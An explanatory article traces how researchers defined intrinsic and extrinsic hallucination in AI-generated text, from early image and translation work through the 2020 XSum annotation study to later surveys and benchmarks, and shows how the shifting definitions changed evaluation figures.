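# How the meaning of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination changed, and what that did to AI evaluation

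## What researchers meant by hallucination before 2020

In AI research, a hallucination is an output that looks sound but lacks support. Researchers disagree about whether that support should come from a document given to the model, facts about the world, or the model's training text. Since 2020, many have divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they have defined these terms in conflicting ways, so figures for "extrinsic hallucination" in two papers can measure different things. The word "hallucination" already had several meanings before 2020.

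### Sources, standards and truth

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Often its task is conditional generation, which means putting a given input, called the source, into another form. For example, it might summarize a news article, translate a German sentence into English, or turn a table of match statistics into a report. In open-ended generation, the model gets only a request. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami instead of the actual winner, Jon Fosse.

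Every output depends on some input, but an article contains what its summary should state, while a question does not contain its answer. A reader can therefore check the summary against the article, but has to look elsewhere to check the answer about the prize. With no document supplied, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. Some tasks, such as dialogue, fall between these two. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that the source in dialogue may be the earlier conversation, some supplied background sentences, or both, and that researchers tolerate more invention there because a chat partner should also be engaging.

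An invented example helps to separate the terms. Suppose a local newspaper prints two sentences: "The Tarrow Bridge reopened on Monday after eight months of repairs. The bridge dates from 1921." Suppose also that the newspaper has the year wrong, that the bridge in fact dates from 1912, and that it crosses the River Wen, which the article does not mention. Three summaries of the article each contain one of these statements:

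| Statement in the summary | Checked against the article | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge dates from 1912." | Contradicts it | True |
| "The bridge crosses the River Wen." | Absent from it | True |
| "The repairs took three years." | Contradicts it | False |

An output has faithfulness if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factuality if it agrees with the facts of the world, regardless of the source. A summary that repeated the year 1921 would be faithful but false. The reference standard is whatever an evaluator checks an output against, and it affects how many statements fail. All three statements fail when checked against the article, but only the claim about the repairs fails when checked against the facts. The model's training data can also serve as the standard. If most of the training texts had copied the newspaper's mistake, the correct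 year would conflict with them.

The middle column of the table uses what logicians and linguists call entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, the article entails that the repairs lasted more than half a year. Programs that classify pairs of texts label pairs without entailment as either contradictory or neutral. The statement about the River Wen is neutral with respect to the article. A statement that put the bridge over another river would be false but also neutral, so a neutral label doesn't show whether a statement is true.

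Researchers have not always distinguished factuality from faithfulness. Ji and colleagues define factuality by facts about the world, but they note that Dong and colleagues used the source as the fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. Liu and colleagues show the practical result with a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. The date of the bridge produces the same disagreement without involving fiction.

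### Hallucination as a technique

In psychology, a hallucination is roughly a perception that a waking person has without an external cause. Histories of the word in computing begin at different points. Liu and colleagues start with machine translation, while Ji and colleagues trace the word's first appearance to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's work on images of faces. Other accounts go back to a doctoral thesis of 1986, which used the word earlier.

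Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to design a neural network that would remove noise from fingerprints. Fingerprints are matched by the points where ridges end or branch, and sweat pores and smudges create false ones. The network would first produce clean, plausible fingerprint patterns from random input. Mjolsness would then modify it so that a noisy, real print produced a similar clean pattern. "Hallucination" referred only to the first stage, whose output looked like a fingerprint but corresponded to no actual finger. The second stage was harder, and Mjolsness reported only partial success with it. Mjolsness defended the thesis at the California Institute of Technology in September 1985, about fourteen years before Baker and Kanade's work on faces. It is not necessarily the origin of their use of the term, because they were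 doing something different.

Faces in surveillance pictures are often tiny. In *Hallucinating Faces*, a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, Baker and Kanade (1999) proposed enlarging them with the help of a collection of sharp photographs of other faces. For each point in the enlarged picture, the program finds the face in the collection that best matches the small picture at that spot and copies its pattern of fine detail. It then computes the image that best fits both the copied detail and the original pixels. Baker and Kanade wrote that the added pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated."

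This was the aim, and researchers could measure how well a method achieved it. In the conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000) shrank photographs of 100 people, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals. Given about 5,000 training samples, the method almost never did worse than a standard way of interpolating between pixels. It did worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned from faces. Researchers could therefore check whether a hallucinated eyebrow was right by looking at the original photograph. Baker and Kanade also noted that enlargement adds no new information, but they listed as a benefit that a person who saw the enlarged face would be much more confident in judging whether they had met its owner. Unearned confidence was much of what later troubled researchers who complained about hallucinated text.

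### Hallucination as a fault

By 2015 the word was being used, half in jest, for invented text. A researcher trained a small network on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia pages to predict one character at a time, then had it generate new pages. One contained a Yahoo web address that does not exist, and the researcher remarked that the model had just hallucinated it. The same blog post used the word, with evident delight, for pages of fake algebraic geometry. Nobody had asked the network for a citation, and it had no source to misreport, so the address could only be checked against the real world. Later accounts that list the remark as an early report of an incorrect citation make it sound more serious than it was.

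Machine translation researchers gave the word a stricter meaning. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, cited in most later papers as Lee et al.) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". The researchers described a method for provoking such translations, found that many common translation network designs were susceptible, and made the failures rarer by augmenting the training data. Work on older, statistical translation systems had reportedly used the word for a fault in the 2000s.

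*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes their test, which compares two translations by the same system. The experimenter has the system translate a sentence, then makes a small change to the input and has it translate again. Each translation gets a BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how far its words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation. The second translation counts as a hallucination if the first scores at least a set minimum and the second scores below a set maximum. The 2022 paper set the minimum at 20 and the maximum at 3.

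A score below 3 means that the output has almost nothing in common with a human translation, so the test catches only severe failures. It would miss a translation that turned Thursday into Tuesday and got everything else right, although that mistake might matter more to a traveller than obvious nonsense would. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later distinguished hallucinations under perturbation, which small changes to the input provoke, from natural ones, which occur without them. Translation researchers still treated hallucination in their field as extreme and rather separate from that in other tasks. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reserves the term "detached hallucinations" for the most severe case, in which the output has no connection with the source. *Hallucinations in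 Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) holds that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in summarization or question answering.

In image captioning, the unit of hallucination was much smaller: a single object. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied captions that mention objects "not actually in a scene". One model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the picture showed no bench. Two of the three standard scores, which reward similarity to captions written by people, ranked that caption above another model's correct caption.

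The group devised a measure called CHAIR to count such errors. One version divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of all objects mentioned, and a second divides the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object by the number of all captions. On the main test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. For a model called TopDown, the first version gave 6.1% and the second gave 8.4%. Further training to improve one of the standard scores raised TopDown's score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

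The figures also depended on how Rohrbach and colleagues established what was in a picture. They combined annotators' object labels with captions written by people, because each source misses things. Annotators had marked dining tables but not coffee tables, and people seldom mention everything they see. When the researchers used only one source, they found that the measured rate of hallucination rose even though the captions being evaluated were the same, and the extra errors were not real ones.

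To look for causes, the group compared the models' errors with the predictions of two simpler programs, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. In captioning a picture of a plate of broccoli, one model wrongly mentioned a fork. The image-only program had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while "fork" was the words-only program's top prediction. Models that hallucinated more tended to make errors like this one, in which word patterns learned in training overrode the evidence in the picture.

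Systems that generated text from data tables got details wrong and also added information that wasn't in the tables. Later papers cite 2017 work by Wiseman and colleagues, on writing basketball reports from statistics, as an early case. Liu and colleagues say a 2019 paper by Nie and colleagues extended the meaning of hallucination used in translation to such tasks. In a basketball example from Ji and colleagues, the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets. One generated report gives their record as 18–4, and another adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which may well be true but isn't in the table. Ji and colleagues trace such errors largely to the training examples. A dataset may pair a table with an article by a sportswriter who knew more than the table records, and a model trained on many such pairs learns to write things its source does not support.

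All these uses apply the word to output that has the right form but lacks the right basis in the input, such as a clean ridge, a sharp eyebrow or a plausible bench. They differ on whether hallucination is a fault, how much of an output has to be wrong before it counts, and whether a true detail can still be a hallucination. For the enlarged faces, the goal was accuracy, and a hallucinated detail that matched the real face was a success. A translation that added the River Wen to an otherwise good rendering of the bridge article would not count as a hallucination under the perturbation test, because one extra phrase barely changes the score. A caption that mentioned a boat moored just outside the frame would count as one under CHAIR, even though the boat was there.

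## The 2020 annotation study that introduced the two categories

Earlier systems that wrote reports from data tables sometimes misstated what was in the table and sometimes added information that wasn't there. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew a similar distinction for news summaries, calling the two kinds of error intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. The four Google researchers had people mark the unsupported words in 2,500 one-sentence summaries and label each marked passage as intrinsic or extrinsic. Later papers kept the two terms but reworded their definitions.

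### Sorting errors by where the material comes from

Under the 2020 definition, a summary is hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count. Maynez and colleagues then divide hallucinations "by the information source". Intrinsic hallucinations are unsupported claims built from material in the document, while extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside it. The paper formally defines the extrinsic kind as "model generations that ignore the source material altogether", but its introduction describes it less drastically, as adding information that a reader could not directly infer. The examples fit the introduction's description better, since one of them is a single correct date in a sentence that is otherwise on topic.

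The examples come from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's primary for the London mayoral election. One system described Goldsmith as a "Former London mayoral candidate". Another described Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour candidate, as a "Former London mayor". Both phrases rearrange terms from the article, so both are intrinsic. The researchers object only that the article does not confirm either description. It doesn't rule them out either, so the entailment relation is neutral.

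The journalist's summary and one system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct but does not appear in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. "Nigel" is also extrinsic, even though it conflicts with the article, which gives his first name as Zac.

Whether a statement contradicts its source is therefore a separate matter from whether it is intrinsic. The invented article about the Tarrow Bridge, which reopened on Monday after eight months of repairs and supposedly dates from 1921, can supply a case for every combination:

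| | The article is silent | The article contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: material from the article | "The bridge closed on a Monday." | "The bridge reopened in 1921." |
| Extrinsic: material from elsewhere | "The bridge crosses the River Wen." | "The bridge dates from 1912." |

Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic also doesn't depend on whether it is true. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who wrote "President Obama" would be right but would, by this definition, have produced an intrinsic hallucination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program built to correct summaries by replacing names and numbers missing from an article with ones the article contained. In one summary, the program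 changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was correct but not in the article, to 39, turning a true extrinsic hallucination into a false intrinsic one.

Maynez and colleagues also guessed at the cause of each category. Summarization systems of this type have an encoder, which turns the article into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those numbers. They suggested that intrinsic errors come from a poor encoding, and that extrinsic errors come from a decoder that gets too little from the article. Such a decoder behaves more like an open-ended language model and adds outside information, much as the captioning models in Rohrbach and colleagues' study added a fork beside the broccoli. The annotators saw only finished summaries, so their labels could not test either idea.

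The paper uses the term "factual hallucination" for information that is true but absent from the document, and such hallucinations can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Researchers had not agreed on whether a summary may contain factual hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues argued that "hallucinations in summarization are acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided that the summary is factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They had in mind cases like a sports report, which is better when the writer understands the game. In this paper, then, a hallucination is a phrase that the document doesn't support, whether or not it is a fault.

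### Five hundred articles and three annotators

The articles came from XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata assembled from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017 and described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. The documents average 431 words and the summaries 23.

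Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. Each came with the journalist's sentence and summaries from four systems. PTGEN could copy words from the article. TCONVS2S took account of the article's topics. TRANS2S used the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and started its training from random settings. BERTS2S had much the same design but started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text. A fifth system, GPT-TUNED, had produced the summary with the correct "2016", but it did badly on automatic scores, so the researchers left it out of the annotation.

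After two pilot rounds, three trained annotators read each article and summary. They had strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing, mark every span of words the article did not support, and label each span intrinsic or extrinsic. The study counted a summary as containing an intrinsic hallucination only if all three had marked the same word as intrinsic, and it applied the same rule to extrinsic hallucinations. Summaries with no such word in either category counted as faithful.

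At least one annotator marked 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%), but only about 77% met the unanimity rule. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for programs that detect unsupported summaries, later reduced the same annotations to a yes-or-no label. In its version, 10.2% of the summaries are consistent with the article, compared with roughly 23% in the original, presumably because it combined the three votes differently.

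Unanimity was also easier to reach than it sounds. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that the annotators often marked an entire summary when it failed to capture what the article meant. For example, in the sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, one extrinsic span covers almost all of a sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy. Three spans of that length will almost always share a word, but the article may support that word.

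To measure how well the annotators agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For instance, if pairs of annotators gave the same label to 85% of words, and chance alone would have produced 55%, kappa would be 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67. The study's word-level kappas ranged from 0.67 for TRANS2S and BERTS2S to 0.73 for TCONVS2S. Researchers commonly call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though the statisticians who proposed the scale in 1977 gave no evidence for its cutoffs.

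Because the calculation covers three labels at once (faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic), it cannot show whether the annotators were good at telling intrinsic from extrinsic or only at telling supported words from unsupported ones. Agreement was lower in a similar exercise in *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), where two experienced annotators marked intrinsic and extrinsic errors in XSum summaries and reached a kappa of only 0.35. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the *CLIFF* annotators had an additional label, "world knowledge", for additions that Wikipedia confirmed, but they give some reason to doubt that the boundaries are obvious to any careful reader.

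### Why the journalists hallucinated as often as the machines

Between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 76.9% of the sentences by BBC journalists. All figures in the table are percentages of the 500 summaries from each source, and one summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but summary true |
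|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not tested |

The journalists' figure follows from the way XSum was made. XSum used each article's introductory sentence as the summary and removed it from the document. Journalists who put the main facts in the introduction have no need to repeat them below. In one example from Narayan and colleagues, the document begins by explaining where "the incident" took place, but the sentence about a light aircraft that killed two people on a beach is missing. If the same procedure were applied to the bridge article, the document would contain only "The bridge dates from 1921." The name of the bridge, the reopening and the eight months of repairs would all be extrinsic hallucinations, even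 though they are true.

Much of this material consists of names and numbers. Chen and colleagues re-examined the journalists' 500 sentences and found extrinsic hallucinations involving named entities in 35.9% and numbers or quantities in 18.2%. Other counts of the XSum summaries are lower but still high. In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) examined 200 by hand and judged that 55% were incomplete or relied on entities or evidence missing from the article.

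A system trained on about 204,000 of these pairs learns to write BBC introductions, including details that the document can't support. Maynez and colleagues were therefore not surprised by the systems' extrinsic errors. The intrinsic errors are harder to attribute to the data, because every system made them at more than twice the journalists' rate.

The researchers thought it safe to conclude that datasets with longer summaries would have the same problem, but they were too confident about its scale. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared XSum with a dataset from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose summaries are several sentences long and stay closer to the articles. Only 14% of the generated summaries in their CNN and Daily Mail sample contained errors, and most of those errors were intrinsic. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by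 BART, a newer system, were extrinsic, so the balance between the two categories depends heavily on the dataset.

Within a year of the 2020 study, Goyal and Durrett kept its definitions but cited it as showing that 75% of the XSum reference summaries are "noisy or non-factual". The figure counts summaries with unsupported statements. The annotators never checked whether the journalists' sentences were true, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that they were.

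The results also depend on the unit counted, as they did for the two versions of CHAIR. PTGEN had the lowest share of summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, slightly below BERTS2S. But its hallucinated spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1 for BERTS2S, and the annotators marked more of its words as extrinsic in total (12,075 against 9,302).

### Were nine in ten of the additions false?

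The study also found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. If so, tolerating true additions would make little difference in practice. Laban and colleagues relied on this finding when they merged the two categories into a single "inconsistent" label.

The figure comes from a second round of annotation, in which three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 marked summaries was true and could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. Of all BERTS2S summaries, 64.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 6.6% contained one but were still true. This means that 10.3% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were true and just under 90% were not. The paper's text describes the 6.6% as a share of the system's hallucinations, but the full results in its appendix show that it is a share of all 500 summaries. The other systems had a smaller share of true summaries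 among those with extrinsic hallucinations, between 3% and 7%, and "over 90%" is correct for the four systems together.

"Erroneous" covers more than false statements, though. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators said it was, so a two-to-one vote in its favor counted as not factual. The annotators agreed closely in this round, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.91, so this rule probably changed few results. They also needed supporting evidence for everything in the summary, so a claim they couldn't verify made a summary not factual, just as a false claim did.

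A more serious problem is that the annotators judged whole summaries, so the study measured how often a summary with an extrinsic hallucination was entirely true. Cao and Wang give the example of a BART summary about Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City. The name "Wayne" was not in the article but was correct, while "Manchester City" was a mistake. Under the 2020 procedure, the whole summary is counted in the 90% that were not factual, even though the added first name is correct.

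Cao and colleagues checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 XSum summaries by BART. Leaving aside 55 intrinsic errors, they found 862 entities that could not be inferred from the article. Just over half of these (441) were true, and the other 421 were false or impossible to verify. Entities are easier to get right than whole claims, but the change of unit can't explain the entire difference from the 2020 results, because BART was also a better system than the four studied then. Even when half of the added details are true, most summaries can still contain an error. Cao and Wang, who set confirmed world knowledge aside before counting, found at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART summaries.

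### Intrinsic errors and contradictions

Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier, rather than the annotators, to judge whether a summary contradicted its article. The classifier was a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences labelled as entailed, neutral or contradictory. It labelled 20.0% of the journalists' summaries contradictory, whereas the annotators had found intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4%. For BERTS2S the figures were 20.4% and 16.9%. The gap was widest for TCONVS2S, at 33.0% and 17.7%. Of the four systems, TCONVS2S had the highest contradiction and extrinsic rates but the second-lowest intrinsic rate.

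These numbers would be very odd if "intrinsic" simply meant "contradictory", but they are weak evidence about the definitions because the two measures differ in almost every respect. The human figure requires three people to agree on a word, while the classifier gives one label to a whole summary. The paper also describes the test sometimes as whether the summary entails the article and sometimes as whether the article entails the summary, and only the second is a sensible check on a summary.

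The classifier had also been trained on single sentences but was now applied to entire articles. Laban and colleagues gave a classifier of this type a short document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support, and it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When they compared the summary with the document one sentence at a time, the highest score for the last sentence was 0.04. A label of "contradictory" for a journalist's sentence might therefore reflect a real conflict with the article or the classifier's trouble with long texts.

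Entailment correlated with the human judgments more strongly than any other measure the researchers tried. Its correlation was 0.431 with faithfulness and 0.264 with factuality, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two measures rank the summaries identically. The best variant of ROUGE, the standard score, reached 0.197 for faithfulness. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the journalist's sentence, so a system gains points when it reproduces a journalist's unsupported detail.

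For each article, the researchers then used the classifier to select the summary with the highest probability of entailment from the four systems' outputs. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%, and the share that were faithful or true from 34.7% to 38.6%. The main ROUGE score fell from 38.4 to 35.9. The researchers warned that a system could score well on such a measure just by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

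Further training on the human annotations raised the share of faithful summaries only slightly, to 31.7%, but recovered part of the lost ROUGE score. For this training, Maynez and colleagues labelled faithful summaries as entailed and all others as neutral. Summaries with intrinsic hallucinations were therefore labelled neutral rather than contradictory, which is hard to reconcile with reading "intrinsic" as "contradicts the source".

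All four systems are long obsolete, and their error rates are only of historical interest. In early 2023, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions received an average faithfulness rating of 0.97 out of 1 on XSum articles. The journalists' sentences received 0.37. The same model's rating dropped to 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues gave it five XSum articles with the journalists' sentences as examples.

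## How later papers reworded the definitions

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues sorted unsupported statements by where their material came from. Within a year, other researchers were citing their paper for the categories but sorting statements by whether the source contradicted them. Chatbots then created a new problem, because people usually ask them questions without supplying a document to check the answer against. Some researchers therefore dropped the two categories. Others kept the words but checked outputs against world knowledge or the model's training data.

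### From origin to contradiction

The change appeared as early as April 2021, in a survey called *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. It defines an intrinsic error as a fact that is "contradicted to the source document" and an extrinsic error as one that is "neutral" to it, and it equates these with the two kinds of hallucination in the 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues. But "contradictory" and "neutral" are the labels of an entailment classifier, which Maynez and colleagues had used as a separate measurement. In the survey's own example, a summary has "central" where the article has "north". The survey calls this error intrinsic because the two words conflict. Under the 2020 definition, it would be intrinsic only if "central" came from elsewhere in the article.

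In the same month, *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) kept the distinction by origin but adapted it to chatbots that draw on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". It defined an extrinsic hallucination as a response with "a new span of text" that matches no valid triple. An intrinsic hallucination misuses a subject or object already in the graph by claiming a relationship that the graph doesn't contain.

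This is clearer in the artificial errors that Dziri and colleagues made to train a program to spot hallucinated names. For extrinsic errors, they replaced a name in a correct response with another name of the same type that appeared in neither the graph nor the conversation. Replacing a book's author this way would make the sentence conflict with the graph, but they still classed the error as extrinsic because the new name came from outside the graph and conversation. For intrinsic errors, they swapped subject and object, which produced sentences like "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

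Three annotators also judged each of 1,500 responses from a GPT-2 model. Depending on how the model chose its words, between 17.7% and 28.3% of responses contained only extrinsic hallucinations, and between 2.0% and 7.0% contained only intrinsic ones. A definition based on contradiction might well have given different proportions, since a wrong name often conflicts with the right one.

Ji and colleagues spread the new wording in their 2022 survey, which covered summarization, dialogue, question answering, data-to-text generation, translation and image captioning. They defined intrinsic output as output that "contradicts the source content", and extrinsic output as output that "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source". They called this "the categorization from previous works" and cited three papers. Two of these, by Maynez and colleagues and by Dziri and colleagues, do not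 define the categories this way. The third is a survey of summarization, almost certainly the one from April 2021, which does define them this way.

The 2022 survey's main example of an intrinsic hallucination shows the difference. The source states that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. The generated summary is "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021." This contradicts the source, so it is intrinsic in the 2022 sense. But the year 2021 appears nowhere in the source, so the date is extrinsic in the 2020 sense, just as "Nigel" was in a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith. If the summary had wrongly given the year as 2014, the error would have been intrinsic in both senses.

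Other examples in the survey change category in the same way. In one, a translation system turns a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" into "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". Ji and colleagues call this intrinsic, although the Chinese sentence doesn't mention Jerry, just as the article didn't mention Nigel. But one of their dialogue examples fits the older definition better. A chatbot given a passage about Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. The reply is a clear intrinsic error in the 2020 sense because it recombines two names from the passage. It doesn't clearly contradict the passage, though, since the passage doesn't rule out a player called Roger Nadal.

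Ji and colleagues give no reason for changing the definition, and they may not have noticed the change. Their section on summarization repeats the 2020 paper's general definition of hallucination almost word for word and then, "once again", divides hallucinations into contradictions and unverifiable statements. They also credit Dziri and colleagues with "the same definition", though the same sentence goes on to describe the misuse of subjects and objects. Andrea Madotto was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the earlier one does not readily explain the mismatch.

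The new wording had advantages. Ji and colleagues wanted to encourage researchers working on different tasks to collaborate, and a contradiction is much the same thing in a summary, a translation or a description of a table. The two categories also match the labels of entailment classifiers, so a program could in principle assign them. But Ji and colleagues noted that existing measures for summarization scored both kinds of hallucination together because the two were hard to tell apart automatically.

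On the other hand, the 2022 categories give less information about where an error came from. Maynez and colleagues guessed that intrinsic errors come from the encoder and extrinsic ones from the decoder. Testing that guess requires distinguishing between a summary that takes the wrong year from the article (2014) and one that gives a year that isn't in the article (2021), but both errors are intrinsic in the 2022 sense.

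Researchers working on the same task were soon using both meanings. A few months after the survey, *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) still described intrinsic errors as ones that use content from the article and extrinsic errors as ones that ignore it.

### Questions without documents

Ji and colleagues had already faced the problem of having no source text. They wrote that researchers working on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination but concentrated on intrinsic hallucination, "where the source is the world knowledge". In their example, someone asks about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the answer describes it as an index of 30 major US stock indexes, when it is an index of 30 companies. The answer doesn't contradict anything in the question, but the survey counts this ordinary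 factual error as intrinsic because it treats world knowledge as the source.

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) defined the source more narrowly, as the prompt, including any examples in it and any documents added by retrieval (fetching relevant texts and placing them in the model's input before it answers). This is faithful to the 2022 sense, but it makes "extrinsic" almost useless for ordinary questions, where most people want to know whether the answer is wrong. A question about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature neither supports nor contradicts any name, so the right answer (Jon Fosse) is as extrinsic as a wrong one (Haruki Murakami). The paper acknowledges that an extrinsic hallucination is "not necessarily erroneous".

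Two surveys from 2023 replaced the intrinsic and extrinsic categories. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave the 2022 definitions and then "redefined the taxonomy". They argued that the older categories suited systems built for one task, while chatbots do many tasks, are supposed to follow their users' instructions, and mostly make factual errors. Their two main categories are factuality hallucination, in which output conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, and faithfulness hallucination, in which output departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning.

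The survey's factuality category has two parts. Factual inconsistency covers statements that reliable evidence refutes, such as the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. Factual fabrication covers claims that nobody can check against established knowledge. An early version of the survey used the example of unicorns roaming Atlantis around 10,000 BC, and a revised version added a claim about the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", a species that never existed.

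The faithfulness category has three parts. The first covers departures from instructions. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that the capital is Paris, Huang and colleagues count the reply as a hallucination, even though it is true, because the user wanted a translation. The second covers departures from supplied text, such as a summary that moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to the mountain ranges of central Africa. The third covers faulty reasoning, as when a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 but concludes that x is 3. Hallucination in this scheme therefore includes failures that many people would simply call arithmetic errors or failures to follow instructions.

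The other survey comes from researchers at Tencent and several universities. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated since 2023 before its journal publication, distinguishes three kinds of conflict, in which a model's output conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, or with world knowledge. It calls the second kind "context-conflicting" and gives the example of a model that is asked about the commissioner of the National Basketball Association, starts by discussing Adam Silver, and then continues as if the commissioner were Stern, Silver's predecessor.

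Zhang and colleagues likewise thought that the meaning of "hallucination" had already "considerably expanded" because language models are so versatile. They added that the models learn from web text containing fabricated, outdated and biased claims, and that the resulting errors are plausible enough to fool people. They counted all claims that nobody can verify as fact-conflicting, because they wanted "a clear and actionable standard", but they acknowledged that some researchers disagree. A proposal for a research paper, for example, can't be verified against world knowledge but may be sensible.

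Zhang and colleagues' input-conflicting category is also broader than the word "conflicting" suggests. They gave a Llama model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs, then asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, though it would clearly be extrinsic under both the 2020 and the 2022 definitions.

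In July 2024 the AI researcher Lilian Weng gave the word "extrinsic" yet another reference standard, the training data. In the widely read blog post *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Weng (2024) complained that people had begun to use "hallucination" for almost any mistake by a model. Weng proposed to reserve the word for fabricated output, and divided that into in-context hallucination, which is inconsistent with the supplied material, and extrinsic hallucination, which the training data do not support.

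Nobody can search an entire training set for conflicts every time a model answers a question. Weng therefore suggested treating the training data as "a proxy for world knowledge" and checking answers against the outside world instead, adding that a model should admit when it doesn't know something. Although the training data remain the standard in principle, checking against the world is a reasonable substitute when the training texts are accurate and up to date. The two standards give different results where the texts contain a mistake, such as the newspaper's wrong date for the Tarrow Bridge.

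### Training data as the standard

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rejected this substitution in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the *training data*" and an intrinsic one as output that is "not consistent with the *input context*". They classify a false answer that agrees with the training data as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung co-wrote both *HalluLens* and the 2022 survey, so some of the same people are responsible for both senses.

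The change was deliberate this time. Bang and colleagues wrote that they were "redefining" the categories for language models because researchers had been unclear about what the "source" was when a model answered from memory. But they called the categories in the 2022 survey "original", which leaves out Maynez and colleagues, whose work the survey cites.

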